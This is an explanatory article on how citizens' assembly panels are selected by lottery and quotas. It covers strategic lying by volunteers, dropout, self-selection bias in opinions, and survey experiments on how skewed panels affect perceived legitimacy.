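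### False answers

Quotas also give volunteers a reason to lie. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, examine how much a volunteer could gain by giving false answers on the reply form. In their example, 100 people volunteer for a 10-seat panel on climate policy. A fifth of the population is less concerned about climate change, so this group is due two seats, but only four of the volunteers belong to it. A concerned volunteer who answers honestly is one of 96 people competing for eight seats, a chance of about 8%. By claiming to be less concerned, the same person would be one of five competing for two seats, a chance of 40%.

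The lie also has a 40% chance of taking a seat from someone who really is less concerned. It is easy to think of, since anyone could guess that unconcerned people rarely volunteer for a climate panel. Organisers can't check an opinion the way they can check a date of birth, so quotas on opinions are the easiest to cheat, even though they may have made Sweden's climate assembly more like the public.

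Some incentive to lie is unavoidable whenever a skewed pool has to produce a representative panel, but leximin can make that incentive much larger than necessary. Suppose the quotas require that half the panel be graduates and that half be unworried about the climate. The pool is mostly worried graduates, with some unworried graduates and some worried non-graduates, but no unworried non-graduates. The only way to meet both quotas is to fill half the seats with unworried graduates and the other half with worried non-graduates, which leaves worried graduates with no chance of selection.

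Now one of the worried graduates claims to be an unworried non-graduate. The other worried graduates can then serve only on panels that include the liar, and each of those panels has room for exactly one of them. Leximin raises the lowest chances of selection as far as possible, so it puts the liar, who had no chance before lying, on every panel.

Flanigan and colleagues tested this weakness on eight real pools. Leximin remained easy to manipulate even when they enlarged the pools to at least 100 volunteers per seat by copying the people in them. A volunteer could manipulate it just by claiming to have the most underrepresented value of every trait, which requires only a rough idea of who tends to volunteer.

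They propose rules that penalise high chances of selection, such as one that makes the highest chance in the pool as low as possible. Under these rules, the gain from lying shrinks quickly as the pool grows, and even doubling today's pools would help considerably. But in all eight pools, the two such rules they tested gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection, the problem leximin was meant to solve.

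Baharav and Flanigan try to avoid both extremes with a rule they call Goldilocks. It looks for the lottery that makes this sum as small as possible:

(highest chance / equal chance) + (equal chance / lowest chance)

A very high chance makes the first term large, and a very low one makes the second term large. In most of the real pools studied, Goldilocks brought the lowest and highest chances close to their best possible values at the same time. No theorem guarantees this for every pool. For example, when only a few volunteers can fill a quota, any rule has to give them high chances.

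These studies measure how much people could gain by lying, but they don't measure how often people lie. They also make the pessimistic assumptions that lying has no downside and that liars may know exactly who else is in the pool. Someone who is only curious about an assembly may not bother to lie to get in. The incentive to lie would grow if panels gained real power, or if they paid as well as the Good Council did.

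### Replacing people who drop out

Dropout can unbalance a panel that met every quota when it was drawn. Organisers keep alternates, but they have to choose them before they know who will drop out.

Suppose the 20-seat panel from the opening example has four alternates, and that each non-graduate has a 20% chance of dropping out and each graduate a 5% chance. These rates are invented, but Assos and colleagues also found that non-graduates were more likely to drop out. With two graduates and two non-graduates as alternates, the organisers can restore the balance of 8 graduates and 12 non-graduates about 56% of the time, assuming all the alternates turn up. With one graduate and three non-graduates, they can do so about 75% of the time. With four non-graduates, this falls to 62%, because nobody can replace a missing graduate.

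With six or seven quota traits, nobody can work out the best mix of alternates by hand. Assos and colleagues use records of past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, then simulate many possible sets of dropouts. Their software searches for the group of alternates that would repair the panel best on average across the simulations. On data from real assemblies, this method produced more representative panels than the usual methods and needed fewer alternates.

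The estimated dropout rates will often be wrong, and the researchers describe their data as far from ideal for the purpose. The software handles these errors much more safely if it minimizes the total amount by which the repaired panel misses its quotas, because the damage then grows only in proportion to the error. If it counts only whether the panel meets every quota, a tiny error in the estimates can lead it to choose alternates who are almost useless. Either way, the software picks the alternates who fit best, so these places depend much less on luck than the original seats do.

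In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026) choose panel members so that those who remain after dropouts will still be representative. They treat this as a game between an organiser who tries to keep the final panel close to its targets and an opponent who tries to push it away from them. They also examine the trade-off between protecting against dropouts and giving volunteers equal chances. In the opening example, organisers who expect a fifth of non-graduates to drop out could draw 15 of them to end up with 12, which would raise each non-graduate volunteer's chance of being drawn from 40% to 50%.

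## Biases that quotas leave in place

Selection algorithms can balance a panel only on the traits that organisers record and set quotas for. A panel may match the public on all these traits and still differ in opinion, because people with certain opinions are more willing to volunteer. A short formula gives the size of the difference.

### How willingness shifts opinion

Suppose each person has an opinion *y*, which is 1 if they support a measure and 0 if they oppose it, and a willingness *w*, the chance that they will accept an invitation. If organisers invite people at random, people enter the pool in proportion to their willingness. The expected share of supporters in a large pool is then

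(average of *w* × *y*) / (average of *w*)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Subtracting the public's average opinion from the expression above therefore gives

pool's average opinion − public's average opinion = (covariance of *w* and *y*) / (average of *w*)

Flygare and Hedlin's *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* credits this result to Bethlehem (1988). Suppose half the public supports a measure, and 6% of supporters and 4% of opponents accept invitations. The average willingness is 5%. The average of *w* × *y* is 3%, because half the public contributes 6% and the other half contributes nothing. The covariance is 3% − (5% × 0.5) = 0.5%, and dividing by 5% gives a bias of 10 percentage points, so the pool is 60% in favour. Counting people gives the same answer, since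 10,000 letters would bring in 300 supporters and 200 opponents.

The pool's makeup here depends only on the ratio between the two acceptance rates. If a better letter doubles both, to 12% and 8%, the pool is still 60% in favour. If higher pay adds ten points to each, the rates become 16% and 14% and the pool falls to 53%. If an appeal works only on supporters and raises their rate to 9%, the pool rises to 69%. The U.S. National Academies warn of a similar problem in surveys, where extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may even increase the bias in some estimates.

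The covariance also depends on the question. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, estimated how American survey results would change if nonrespondents were included. The correction was substantial for a few questions about attitudes and negligible for most. How closely a panel's views match the public's could likewise vary widely from one proposal to the next.

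Organisers can't calculate the covariance for their own pool because they don't know the opinions of people who never replied and can only estimate willingness to serve from recorded traits, as Flanigan and colleagues did.

### When an education quota helps

Whether a quota removes the bias depends on why supporters of a measure volunteer more often than opponents. In each of three invented towns, half the adults have a degree and half support the measure.

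| | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among graduates / others | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| Acceptance, graduate supporters / opponents | 9% / 6% | 7.5% / 7.5% | 6% / 9% |
| Acceptance, other supporters / opponents | 3% / 2% | 2.5% / 2.5% | 2% / 3% |
| Support in the pool | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Expected support on a panel with an education quota | 60% | 50% | 42% |

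In Town A, supporters of the measure are one and a half times as willing to serve as opponents at every level of education. Graduates make up three-quarters of the volunteer pool, and a quota reduces them to half the seats. But 60% of volunteers support the measure among both graduates and non-graduates, so the panel is still 60% in favour however the organisers divide the seats between them.

In Town B, supporters volunteer more only because they are more likely to be graduates. Among people with the same education, supporters and opponents are equally willing to volunteer, so the education quota removes the whole bias.

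Town C's pool matches the public's views on the measure only because two errors happen to cancel out. The pool has too many graduates, who tend to support the measure, but opponents are more likely to volunteer among both graduates and non-graduates. The quota corrects only the first error, so the panel ends up with too many opponents.

In general, the bias that remains after a quota is the average of the formula's results within each group, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) quotes a review by Prosser and Mellon that makes the same distinction for polls. Pollsters can easily correct for low response in a whole demographic group, but they can correct for differences within a group only if they know what drives those differences and how common it is in the population. The paper also cites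 earlier work showing that conventional weighting can make bias worse, as the quota does in Town C.

### A test against an election

Elections offer a rare chance to compare a balanced sample with the true answer. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a 2024 survey of 60,000 American adults. To build the sample, the organisers drew adults from census data and matched each one to the most similar person in a polling company's pool of respondents, using traits such as gender and race. This is much like using quotas to pick a panel from volunteers.

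The matched sample still had too few Trump voters. Even among respondents whom official records confirmed as voters, it missed Trump's share of the vote by about 12 points in a typical state, compared with 7 for Harris. These figures are unweighted, so they overstate the error in what pollsters would publish. Some respondents may also have hidden their choice, though Chooi attributes the error to who responded.

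A very weak relationship was enough to cause this. Chooi uses a version of the bias formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between responding and holding the opinion, *f* is the share of the population that responds, and *σ* is the spread of opinion, which is 0.5 for an even split. In the full sample, *ρ* averaged about −0.0044 for Trump voters. In Texas, 4,222 people responded and over 11 million voted, so the square-root term is about 52, and a correlation that small produces an error of around 11 points. Chooi estimates that the Texas sample predicted Trump's share no better than a random sample of 19 people would have.

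Organisers of lottery panels approach far fewer people, and a larger proportion of them respond. At a 5% acceptance rate, the square root is 4.4, so a correlation of about 0.046, which is still too weak to notice in everyday life, is needed to produce the 10-point bias in the first example.

Chooi cut the typical error from 13 points to 5 by applying the correlation from the 2016 election to the 2024 sample. Pollsters can make this kind of correction because elections reveal their past errors, but recommendations are not routinely put to a referendum that would reveal a panel's errors.

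### What the replies alone can establish

When few people accept an invitation, public opinion could lie anywhere within a wide range, and Dominitz and Manski give a general formula for its limits. If a share *r* of those approached respond, and a share *m* of the respondents support a measure, total support lies between *m* × *r* and *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*). These worst-case bounds are 1 − *r* apart, which is the share who did not respond, so inviting more people does not narrow them.

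Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to report a "total margin of error" that combines this uncertainty with sampling error. For *N* respondents it is

½ × √(*r*² / *N* + (1 − *r*)²)

The formula applies to an estimate halfway between the bounds. The paper's example is a *New York Times* poll from summer 2024, in which interviewers tried to reach more than 113,000 people and 1,532 answered. The newspaper reported a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, but the formula gives a margin of 49 points.

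Assuming nothing is too pessimistic, since even bad election polls rarely miss by anything like 49 points. Assuming a limit on how much willingness can vary gives a more useful range. A pool that is 60% in favour has 1.5 supporters for every opponent. If either group could be up to twice as willing to serve as the other, the public could have between 0.75 and 3 supporters per opponent, or between 43% and 75% support. A twofold gap is realistic, because in the Good Council's recruitment, people who thought the distribution of wealth unfair registered about twice as often as those who thought it fair.

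### Chance in a small panel

Drawing a small panel adds sampling error to the bias in the pool. Under simple random sampling, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For an evenly split public, the margin of sampling error is about 15 percentage points either way for a panel of 40 people and 10 for a panel of 100. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) reports that the median panel in the OECD's database has 40 members. The political theorist Robert Dahl proposed a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens.

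Quotas reduce sampling error if the traits they cover predict opinion, but usually not by much. In Town B, where graduates and others disagree sharply, an education quota only reduces the margin of error for a 40-person panel from 15.5 points to 14.2.

A larger panel does not correct the bias from self-selection. Suppose the public is evenly split on a question but the pool of volunteers is 60% in favour. A random draw of 40 volunteers will usually be between 45% and 75% in favour, a range that includes the true figure of 50%. A draw of 1,000 will usually be between 57% and 63%, which excludes it. The larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the volunteers' opinion, which differs from the public's. The bias is hard to detect with 40 seats, because even an unbiased draw from the public would produce 24 or more supporters (60%) about 13% of the time.

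### Traits that people want represented

Organisers can't set quotas for everything, so they have to decide which traits matter most. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) put this question to the British public through two surveys on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. One of the researchers works for the Sortition Foundation.

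Respondents saw pairs of invented people and chose which would better represent them in a citizens' assembly. Each profile listed gender, age, type of area, ethnicity, disability, education and region. In the first survey, 1,151 people each made five choices for a general-purpose assembly and five for a climate assembly. Profiles for the general-purpose assembly also listed party, and those for the climate assembly also listed concern about climate change. In the second survey, 576 people each made ten choices for a climate assembly, using profiles that listed both. On each trait, invented people randomly matched the respondent about half the time, so the researchers could measure how much a mismatch reduced the chance of being chosen.

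The table gives each trait's mismatch effect as a share of the total for all the traits shown.

| | General assembly | Climate assembly, concern shown | Climate assembly, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 36% | – | 28% |
| Climate concern | – | 38% | 22% |
| Age | 14% | 13% | 11% |
| Region | 14% | 15% | 12% |
| Education | 11% | 9% | 11% |
| Gender | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| Ethnicity | 8% | 9% | 8% |
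| Type of area | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Disability | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Political and climate attitudes each mattered more than any single demographic trait, though the demographic traits together made up half or more of the total. The demographic traits mattered more to some people than to others. In the general task, a mismatch in gender lowered the chance of being chosen by 12 points among women and 5 among men. A mismatch in age lowered it by 21 points among people under 30 and by 10 to 12 points in the older groups.

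Respondents to the second survey were asked what else would help, and the most common suggestion, from 27 people, was a quality such as listening or openness. One respondent to the first survey "couldn't care less about my representative's background" and cared only that the representative shared their views.

The question's wording may have influenced the answers. Respondents were asked who would represent them "as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns", which encourages people to look for someone like themselves. The word "concerns" may even have drawn attention to the line about climate concern. Choosing between two strangers is also different from judging a whole panel, since someone who wants a representative from their own party may still want the other parties on the panel.

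### Quotas as stand-ins for climate concern

Kalayci and colleagues then tested whether demographic and party quotas would also balance panels on climate concern, without a quota for it. They treated the 1,151 respondents to the first survey as a pool and drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four rules, using the leximin algorithm for the rules that had quotas. They measured each panel's error as the share of members who would have to be replaced for its mix of climate concern to match the pool's.

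| Rule | Average error | Seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Quotas on seven demographic traits | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas plus party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Demographic quotas plus party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than a uniform draw. Adding a party quota barely helped, even though 69% of Green supporters in this pool were very concerned about the climate, compared with 15% of Reform UK supporters. The researchers repeated the test with panels of 20 to 80 people and with tighter and looser quotas. A quota on climate concern always reduced the average error, while the other quotas sometimes reduced it and sometimes increased it.

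The simulation does not test whether quotas can correct a pool that self-selection has already skewed. The pool consisted of survey respondents, 61% of whom had a degree, and the researchers compared the panels with that pool instead of the British public. Every rule also gave each respondent the same chance of a seat, so none could favour concerned people on average, and the errors in the table are only chance differences between draws.

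In a rough test using the paper's counts of climate concern by party, a party quota is again a poor substitute for a quota on concern. Suppose the 1,151 respondents were the whole public, 38% of whom are very concerned, and that very concerned people were twice as willing to volunteer as everyone else. The pool of volunteers would then be 55% very concerned. A perfect party quota would lower this only to 53%, because very concerned people would also be more willing to volunteer within each party.

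### Should panels claim to represent the public?

Spada and Peixoto, who support citizens' assemblies, argue that advocates should stop justifying them as representative of the population. Small panels, incomplete address lists and widespread refusals undermine that claim. In the OECD cases that report an acceptance rate, the median is 4%.

They also point out that members influence one another, so a panel's conclusions depend partly on who spoke persuasively and how the discussion happened to go. A second panel with the same starting opinions might reach a different conclusion. They argue that organisers would have to run several panels independently and average the results to find out what the public would think after deliberating. Averaging could work if every panel ranked the same options, but it would be much harder if each wrote its own proposals.

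Quotas can't guarantee that a panel includes every combination of traits. In Spada and Peixoto's example, which uses five traits, a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person with each combination.

Kyle Redman, who designs panels, defends them in *How representative is it really?*, an exchange of letters with Spada and Peixoto. He requires 80% support for a recommendation, so that moderate errors in the panel's make-up would not reverse the result. The arithmetic supports this if opinions are fixed. If 80% of a 40-person panel is in favour, support in the volunteer pool could be as low as 68% because of sampling error. If supporters were also twice as willing to volunteer, support among the public would still be just over half.

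Spada and Peixoto reply that members' opinions are not fixed. A panel that lacks people with an important counterargument may reach 80% agreement because nobody made that argument. The Good Council's near-agreement on a tax design, for example, could not show what the public thought. A high threshold also favours the status quo, because mild proposals pass more easily than radical ones.

Another defence is that a panel is meant to bring together diverse views, not to estimate public opinion. Spada and Peixoto accept that quotas can promote diversity and prevent freak results such as an all-male panel. Diversity is a sensible goal for a group that has to spot problems and invent solutions. On this view, it hardly matters whether 45% or 55% of members support a measure, as long as both sides are well represented.

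Self-selection can still remove a view from a panel altogether. If 10% of the public hold a view, a random panel of 40 has a 1.5% chance of including nobody who holds it. If those people are a quarter as willing to volunteer as everyone else, the chance rises to 33%. Advocates who use the diversity defence also give up a claim they often want to make, because a panel chosen for its range of views can't show that, say, 70% of the public would agree with its proposal.

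Redman ends by calling panels "broadly representative – just not statistically representative". That seems fair if "broadly" means that the panel resembles the population on the traits with quotas, but it misleads readers who take it to cover opinions as well.

Panels may still be more inclusive than open meetings. Before Germany's 2019 assembly on democracy, the organisers held six regional conferences that anyone could attend. About 90% of attendees had a strong interest in politics, compared with 47% of the assembly's members. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the organisers also invited politicians and campaign groups to the conferences. Spada and Peixoto know of only one study that compared random and open invitations to similar events, and it found little difference in inclusiveness. In an earlier essay, *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies and similar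 innovations*, Spada writes that good discussion in small groups does not require a lottery, since an open meeting could choose a diverse group to do the work.

Spada and Peixoto prefer two narrower justifications. A panel can include people whom a particular process has left out, as when the organisers of a 2014 assembly in Vancouver made a special effort to recruit renters, whom earlier planning meetings had failed to attract. A lottery also makes it harder for an organised group to take over. When the Obama White House let the public vote on questions for the president, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a pressure group. A lottery would have made such a campaign much less effective, even if few of the people invited had accepted. Claiming more than this is risky, because Germann found in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of)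 Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* that people regard a panel as less legitimate when they learn of even minor biases in its make-up.

### Quotas on attitudes

Organisers can also try to remove the bias directly by setting quotas on attitudes. The 2019 German assembly set quotas only for traits such as age, gender, education and migration background. In a survey of its members, 45% said that citizens should decide important issues instead of politicians, compared with 35% of the public. This mattered because the assembly was considering whether to give citizens more say. Only 4% of its members reported not voting in the last federal election, a much smaller share than in the electorate. Researchers who evaluated the assembly concluded that organisers need quotas on attitudes to reach politically alienated people, and pointed to a 2017 British assembly on Brexit that had used them.

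An attitude quota balances the attitude it covers almost by definition, but only partly balances related opinions, as happened with views on taxes under the Good Council's fairness quota. A quota for non-voters would have the same weakness, because the non-voters who agree to spend several days discussing politics are probably less alienated than those who refuse.

To set a quota on an attitude, organisers also need to know how common it is. They can use a census for age or education, but for most opinions they have to rely on surveys, which have their own non-response problems. Suppose 30% of the public distrust politicians, but a survey finds only 20% because distrustful people avoid surveys. A 40-seat panel that matches the survey will have eight distrustful members when it should have twelve. Election results provide a more reliable benchmark for quotas on past votes, although some people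 misremember or hide how they voted.

A quota on attitudes also depends on how the question is worded. More people may call themselves concerned about the climate than would accept higher fuel taxes, so a panel could match the public on one question but not the other. Whoever writes the question helps decide which disagreement the panel will reflect, and on a contested topic each side will have its own preference. More questions would cover more disagreements but make the quotas harder to fill. Climate Assembly UK already had too few unconcerned volunteers to fill a single quota on climate concern.

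Quotas on opinions are the easiest to cheat. Organisers could reduce the temptation by asking several questions without revealing which ones determine the quotas, but this would make the selection less transparent.

These problems are easiest to manage when a topic has one well-known dividing line and a reliable benchmark, as Brexit did after the referendum. On a new topic, where few people have settled opinions and surveys disagree, an attitude quota may only replace an unknown bias with one that the organisers have chosen. Organisers could instead ask every volunteer the same questions as a good national survey and publish the comparison, without using the answers to pick the panel. Readers could then see some of the bias, though it would remain, and volunteers would have no reason to lie.

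## Legitimacy claims and the survey experiments that test them

How much these biases matter depends on what advocates claim for a panel. They make four claims, often without separating them: everyone had an equal chance of a seat, the members resemble the public, their conclusions show what the public would think if it were informed, and their advice therefore deserves weight. Low acceptance of invitations affects each claim differently. Whether the claims are true is a separate question from perceived legitimacy, which is how far survey respondents accept a panel's right to advise or decide.

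### An equal chance

The OECD's toolbox and the theorist Engelstad both endorse the promise that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of selection. Low acceptance weakens that promise, as a panel on transport held by the Brussels regional parliament in 2017 shows. The parliament's president wrote to 8,000 randomly chosen residents, and 377 (4.7%) accepted. The organisers then drew 40 members from those who accepted, balancing the panel on education and other traits.

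| Highest education | Share of population | Volunteers | Seats in proportion to population | Actual seats | Share of volunteers drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 37% | 9 | 14.7 | 5 | 56% |
| Secondary | 27% | 70 | 10.8 | 20 | 29% |
| Higher | 36% | 298 | 14.5 | 15 | 5% |

Volunteers with only primary schooling were eleven times as likely to get a seat as those with higher education. But if invitations went out in proportion to population, invited people with only primary schooling were still about a third as likely to join the panel as those with higher education.

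Even if many of those who declined simply preferred to stay at home, organizers can defend only the weaker claim that people had a nearly equal chance of being invited.

### Resemblance to the public

On the Brussels panel, people with higher education held almost exactly their proportional share of seats, but people with only primary schooling held a third of theirs. Only nine people with primary schooling volunteered, so no selection algorithm could have given that group its full share of fifteen seats.

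The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, uses data to defend the claim that participants resemble the wider public. In *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin, 2007), he judges whether a sample is representative by what participants thought and knew before they deliberated, as well as by their personal characteristics. Organisers can compare the people who attend the weekend with those who answered the initial survey but stayed at home, which few citizens' assemblies can do. They cannot compare attendees with people who ignored the survey.

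Some political philosophers think a perfect match would be the wrong aim. An article in The Conversation sets out the argument, drawing on Anne Phillips and Iris Marion Young. Phillips is more concerned with urgent cases of political exclusion than with whether a legislature looks like the people. Young used the term "cultural imperialism" for treating a dominant group's experience as everyone's. If a group suffers from this, one member who speaks for it may be heard politely without changing anything.

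Suppose 3% of a population are homeless or very poor. A proportional quota gives them 1.2 seats out of 40. One person can't show that members of the group disagree among themselves, and has nobody to back them up when others misunderstand. Four or five people could show their disagreements and support each other, but that would be about four times the group's proportional share. The same argument applies to people with chronic illnesses or little schooling, and it may justify separate assemblies designed for such groups.

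Low acceptance makes the argument for extra seats more pressing, since disadvantaged groups are often the least likely to volunteer. It also limits how much the seats can help, because the five who accept may be unusually confident or healthy. Organisers also have to decide which groups are disadvantaged enough to deserve extra seats, and adding those seats makes the panel's vote a poor guide to how the public would divide. Publishing minority reports, as The Conversation suggests, would help with this by showing readers who disagreed and why.

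### What an informed public would think

Fishkin's main case for Deliberative Polls is that they show what people would think about an issue under good conditions for thinking about it. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering replacing its state pension with individual investment funds. Nearly 70% of the public supported the idea in ordinary polls, and so did 69% of the participants in a Deliberative Poll before they met. After a weekend of discussion, 29% did. Fishkin explains that the participants had realised they would bear the investment risk themselves.

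To generalize from the participants to the public, we have to assume that the participants began with the same opinions as everyone else, and that everyone else would have changed their minds in the same way. The close match between 69% and nearly 70% supports the first assumption but not the second. If support among people who would never give up a weekend for this had fallen by 20 points instead of 40, support among the whole public would have ended up near 49%. The Deliberative Poll would then have shown a heavy defeat when the whole public would have been about evenly split.

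No one can observe how deliberation would have changed the views of people who refuse to take part. Even quotas on opinion can't fix this, because they balance a panel by people's initial views, not by how they respond to arguments.

The claim is more believable when the shift has an obvious cause. If most participants had not known who would bear the risk, many people who weren't on the panel would probably react the same way on learning it. When the shift depends on weighing one value against another, it is harder to assume that people who didn't take part would change their views in the same way.

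### Advice that deserves weight

Fishkin thinks a government must either listen to people who have not thought about an issue, ignore them, or listen to a sample of people who have thought about it. He compares this to a jury that votes before and after a trial, where nobody would convict on the basis of the first vote.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a different reason, arguing that a group whose members think in different ways tends to solve problems better than a group of individually abler people who think alike. A lottery is a good way to get that variety when a whole nation can't deliberate together. Landemore would give such assemblies real power to make law, and her proposal for a global assembly on AI draws on the same ideas. Her argument doesn't need the panel to mirror the public exactly, but it does need the panel to include the relevant perspectives, and some may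 be missing if few people accept the invitation.

In Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who did not deliberate have no reason to defer to those who did. Her term for what panels ask of them is "blind deference", which she divides into three kinds:

- Politically blind deference means having no reason to expect that the decision will match what you would decide yourself, given your own values and the relevant information.
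- Reflectively blind deference means having no reason of any kind for trusting this decision-maker.
- Informationally blind deference means knowing nothing about the issue.

Lafont objects only to the political kind. A voter who has never thought about fishing quotas can reasonably follow a party that shares their values, but a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin can't expect the candidate to share them. Lafont likens deferring to a panel's majority to tossing the coin, because some members share your values and others don't, and unless the panel is unanimous, you can't tell whether those who do were in the majority. In the Japanese case, 29% still wanted individual funds after a weekend of discussion, so a citizen who had wanted them at the start could not know whether they would have changed their mind or stayed with the 29%.

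Lafont argues that even if the majority is likely to be correct, that does not justify deferring to it, because to make a decision your own, you have to see how it fits with your other beliefs. Someone told that a majority has approved editing the genes of human embryos would not know whether to conclude that the technique is harmless, that its benefits outweigh its risks, or that life does not begin at conception. Nor does people's agreement to defer justify the arrangement, since they could also agree to obey a dictator.

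Lafont's comparison with a coin toss seems too strong. If a panel is a random sample and 80% of it supports a proposal after deliberating, a citizen with no idea how their values bear on the question would have roughly an 80% chance of ending up with the majority. Lafont accepts something close to this, since she agrees with the philosopher Robert Goodin that deferring to majority rule isn't blind if you do it because it will get you your way most often. This reason to defer is weaker for people who already know their values are unusual, such as members of a small religious group.

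But this reply to Lafont works only if the panel is representative, which becomes less certain as the acceptance rate falls. If supporters of the proposal were twice as willing to volunteer as opponents, the panel's 80% support would correspond to about 67% of the public. If volunteers also respond to arguments differently from other people, a citizen who threw the letter away can't work out the chance at all.

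Fishkin replies that deference need not be blind when a panel publishes its reasons. This is a good reply, but it changes the reason for listening to the panel. Someone who reads the panel's reasons and finds them convincing is no longer deferring, and it hardly matters to them who the members were. A recommendation can therefore deserve weight for its arguments at any acceptance rate. A low acceptance rate is a problem when that weight is supposed to come from who the members are, as when people with no view on a referendum vote as the panel advised. Lafont imagines such voters raising a proposal's support from 65% to 80%, which would make it look far more popular than it was.

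Fishkin and Lafont agree more about panels that advise than about panels that decide. Fishkin's ideal is a national "Deliberation Day", a paid holiday on which the whole electorate would meet in local groups, so that hardly anyone would have to defer to the conclusions of a discussion they had missed. Fishkin also points out that many panels fall between advising and deciding, because elected politicians adopt their advice without being bound by it. Those politicians still have to defend the decision to voters, which is much of what Lafont asks for.

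### Telling people about a skewed panel

Organisers want the public to accept a panel's advice. Germann tested how far that depends on the panel's make-up in an experiment with 1,308 people in Ireland in late 2022. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the hypotheses and planned analysis were recorded before the data came in. Ireland was a suitable place for the test because its citizens' assemblies are well known, and 88% of the respondents had heard of the idea.

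Each respondent read one of six randomly assigned versions of an invented decision on a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. In one, parliament decided alone. In another, a panel that closely mirrored the population advised parliament first. In the other four, the panel over-represented either graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income, by either 5 or 20 percentage points. The panel and parliament always went against what the respondent wanted, because people rarely complain about how a decision was made when they like the outcome.

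Germann then asked how fair the process was and how willing people were to accept the result. Compared with parliament alone, the representative panel raised both ratings by 0.17 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, a large effect of about 60% of a standard deviation. When the panel had 5 points too many graduates, the gain fell to 0.09 for fairness and 0.05 for acceptance, and the acceptance gain was too small to distinguish clearly from zero. With 5 points too many people from the other side, the gain fell to about 0.08, and with 20 points too many it disappeared (−0.01). A 20-point excess of graduates seemed to reduce the gain more than a 5-point excess did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

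Graduates themselves did not react differently from other people, although the skew was in their favour.

Five points is a harsh standard because, if the public were evenly split and everyone invited accepted, a random panel of 100 would miss the true split by 5 points or more about 37% of the time. Respondents therefore marked panels down for an error that a fair lottery often produces. Real panels have also come close to the larger figure. In Germany's 2019 assembly, the share of graduates exceeded its target by 17 points.

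The experiment gave people exact figures on one way the panel was skewed, just before asking them to rate the process. Few people learn about a real panel that way. Germann notes that the 2016–18 Irish assembly had too many educated and better-off members and that the Irish media hardly discussed this imbalance.

### Real figures from Luxembourg

For *Fair Enough?*, Paulis and colleagues (2024) used a real panel, the climate assembly that Luxembourg's government convened in 2022. Midway through the process, before the assembly had made any recommendations, they told 2,250 residents about it. They gave most of these residents one true fact about its members and gave a control group none. Everyone then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one.

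A few months earlier, the researchers had asked the same people whether they would accept such an assembly's conclusions. They called the 44% who said yes "enthusiasts" and everyone else, including the undecided, "sceptics".

| Fact given to respondents | Members | Population | Significant change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a master's degree | 40% | 30% | None |
| Have at most upper secondary education | 36% | 46% | Fell among enthusiasts |
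| Have only Luxembourg nationality | 53% | 53% | Rose among sceptics |
| Find politics very interesting | 43% | 24% | None |
| Are satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% | Fell among enthusiasts |
| Put the environment before jobs | 77% | 51% | Fell among enthusiasts |

(The published wording of the last message gives 51% as the share who put the *economy* first, apparently by mistake. If respondents saw that version, the gap would have looked even wider.)

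None of the six facts changed acceptance significantly among respondents as a whole. The control group averaged 6.2, and the group that learned of the perfect match on nationality averaged 6.3. Effects appeared only when the researchers separated people by their earlier attitudes. Sceptics who learned of the match on nationality averaged 6.4, compared with 5.9 for sceptics in the control group, but learning of a skew did not change sceptics' acceptance. Among enthusiasts, learning of the match had no effect, while three of the five skews lowered acceptance.

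Paulis and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of learning something that contradicts your beliefs, which pushes you to revise them. That explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence is thin. Six messages compared in each of two groups gives twelve tests, and four were significant, where chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. However, none of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Only one message reported a fair match, so we can't tell whether sceptics were responding to fairness in general or to nationality in particular.

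Highly educated respondents who learned that the less educated were under-represented rated their acceptance almost a point lower than similar people in the control group, while less educated respondents did not react significantly. This suggests that people were not simply looking out for their own group. Self-interest was easier to see when it came to opinions. Learning that most members prioritized the environment put off the enthusiasts who did not share that view.

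### Where the experiments agree and clash

Germann's findings differ from those of Paulis and colleagues on how the average person reacts to a skewed panel. Germann found a drop for a 5-point skew that would equal about one point on the scale used in Luxembourg. Paulis and colleagues found no drop that large, even though they told people about skews of up to 26 points and had around 300 people in each group, which is almost certainly enough to detect it. The most likely explanation is that the two teams asked about different situations. Germann's Irish respondents were reacting to a policy decision that had gone against them, made in some versions by a panel stacked with their opponents, while respondents in Luxembourg had no decision to react to yet.

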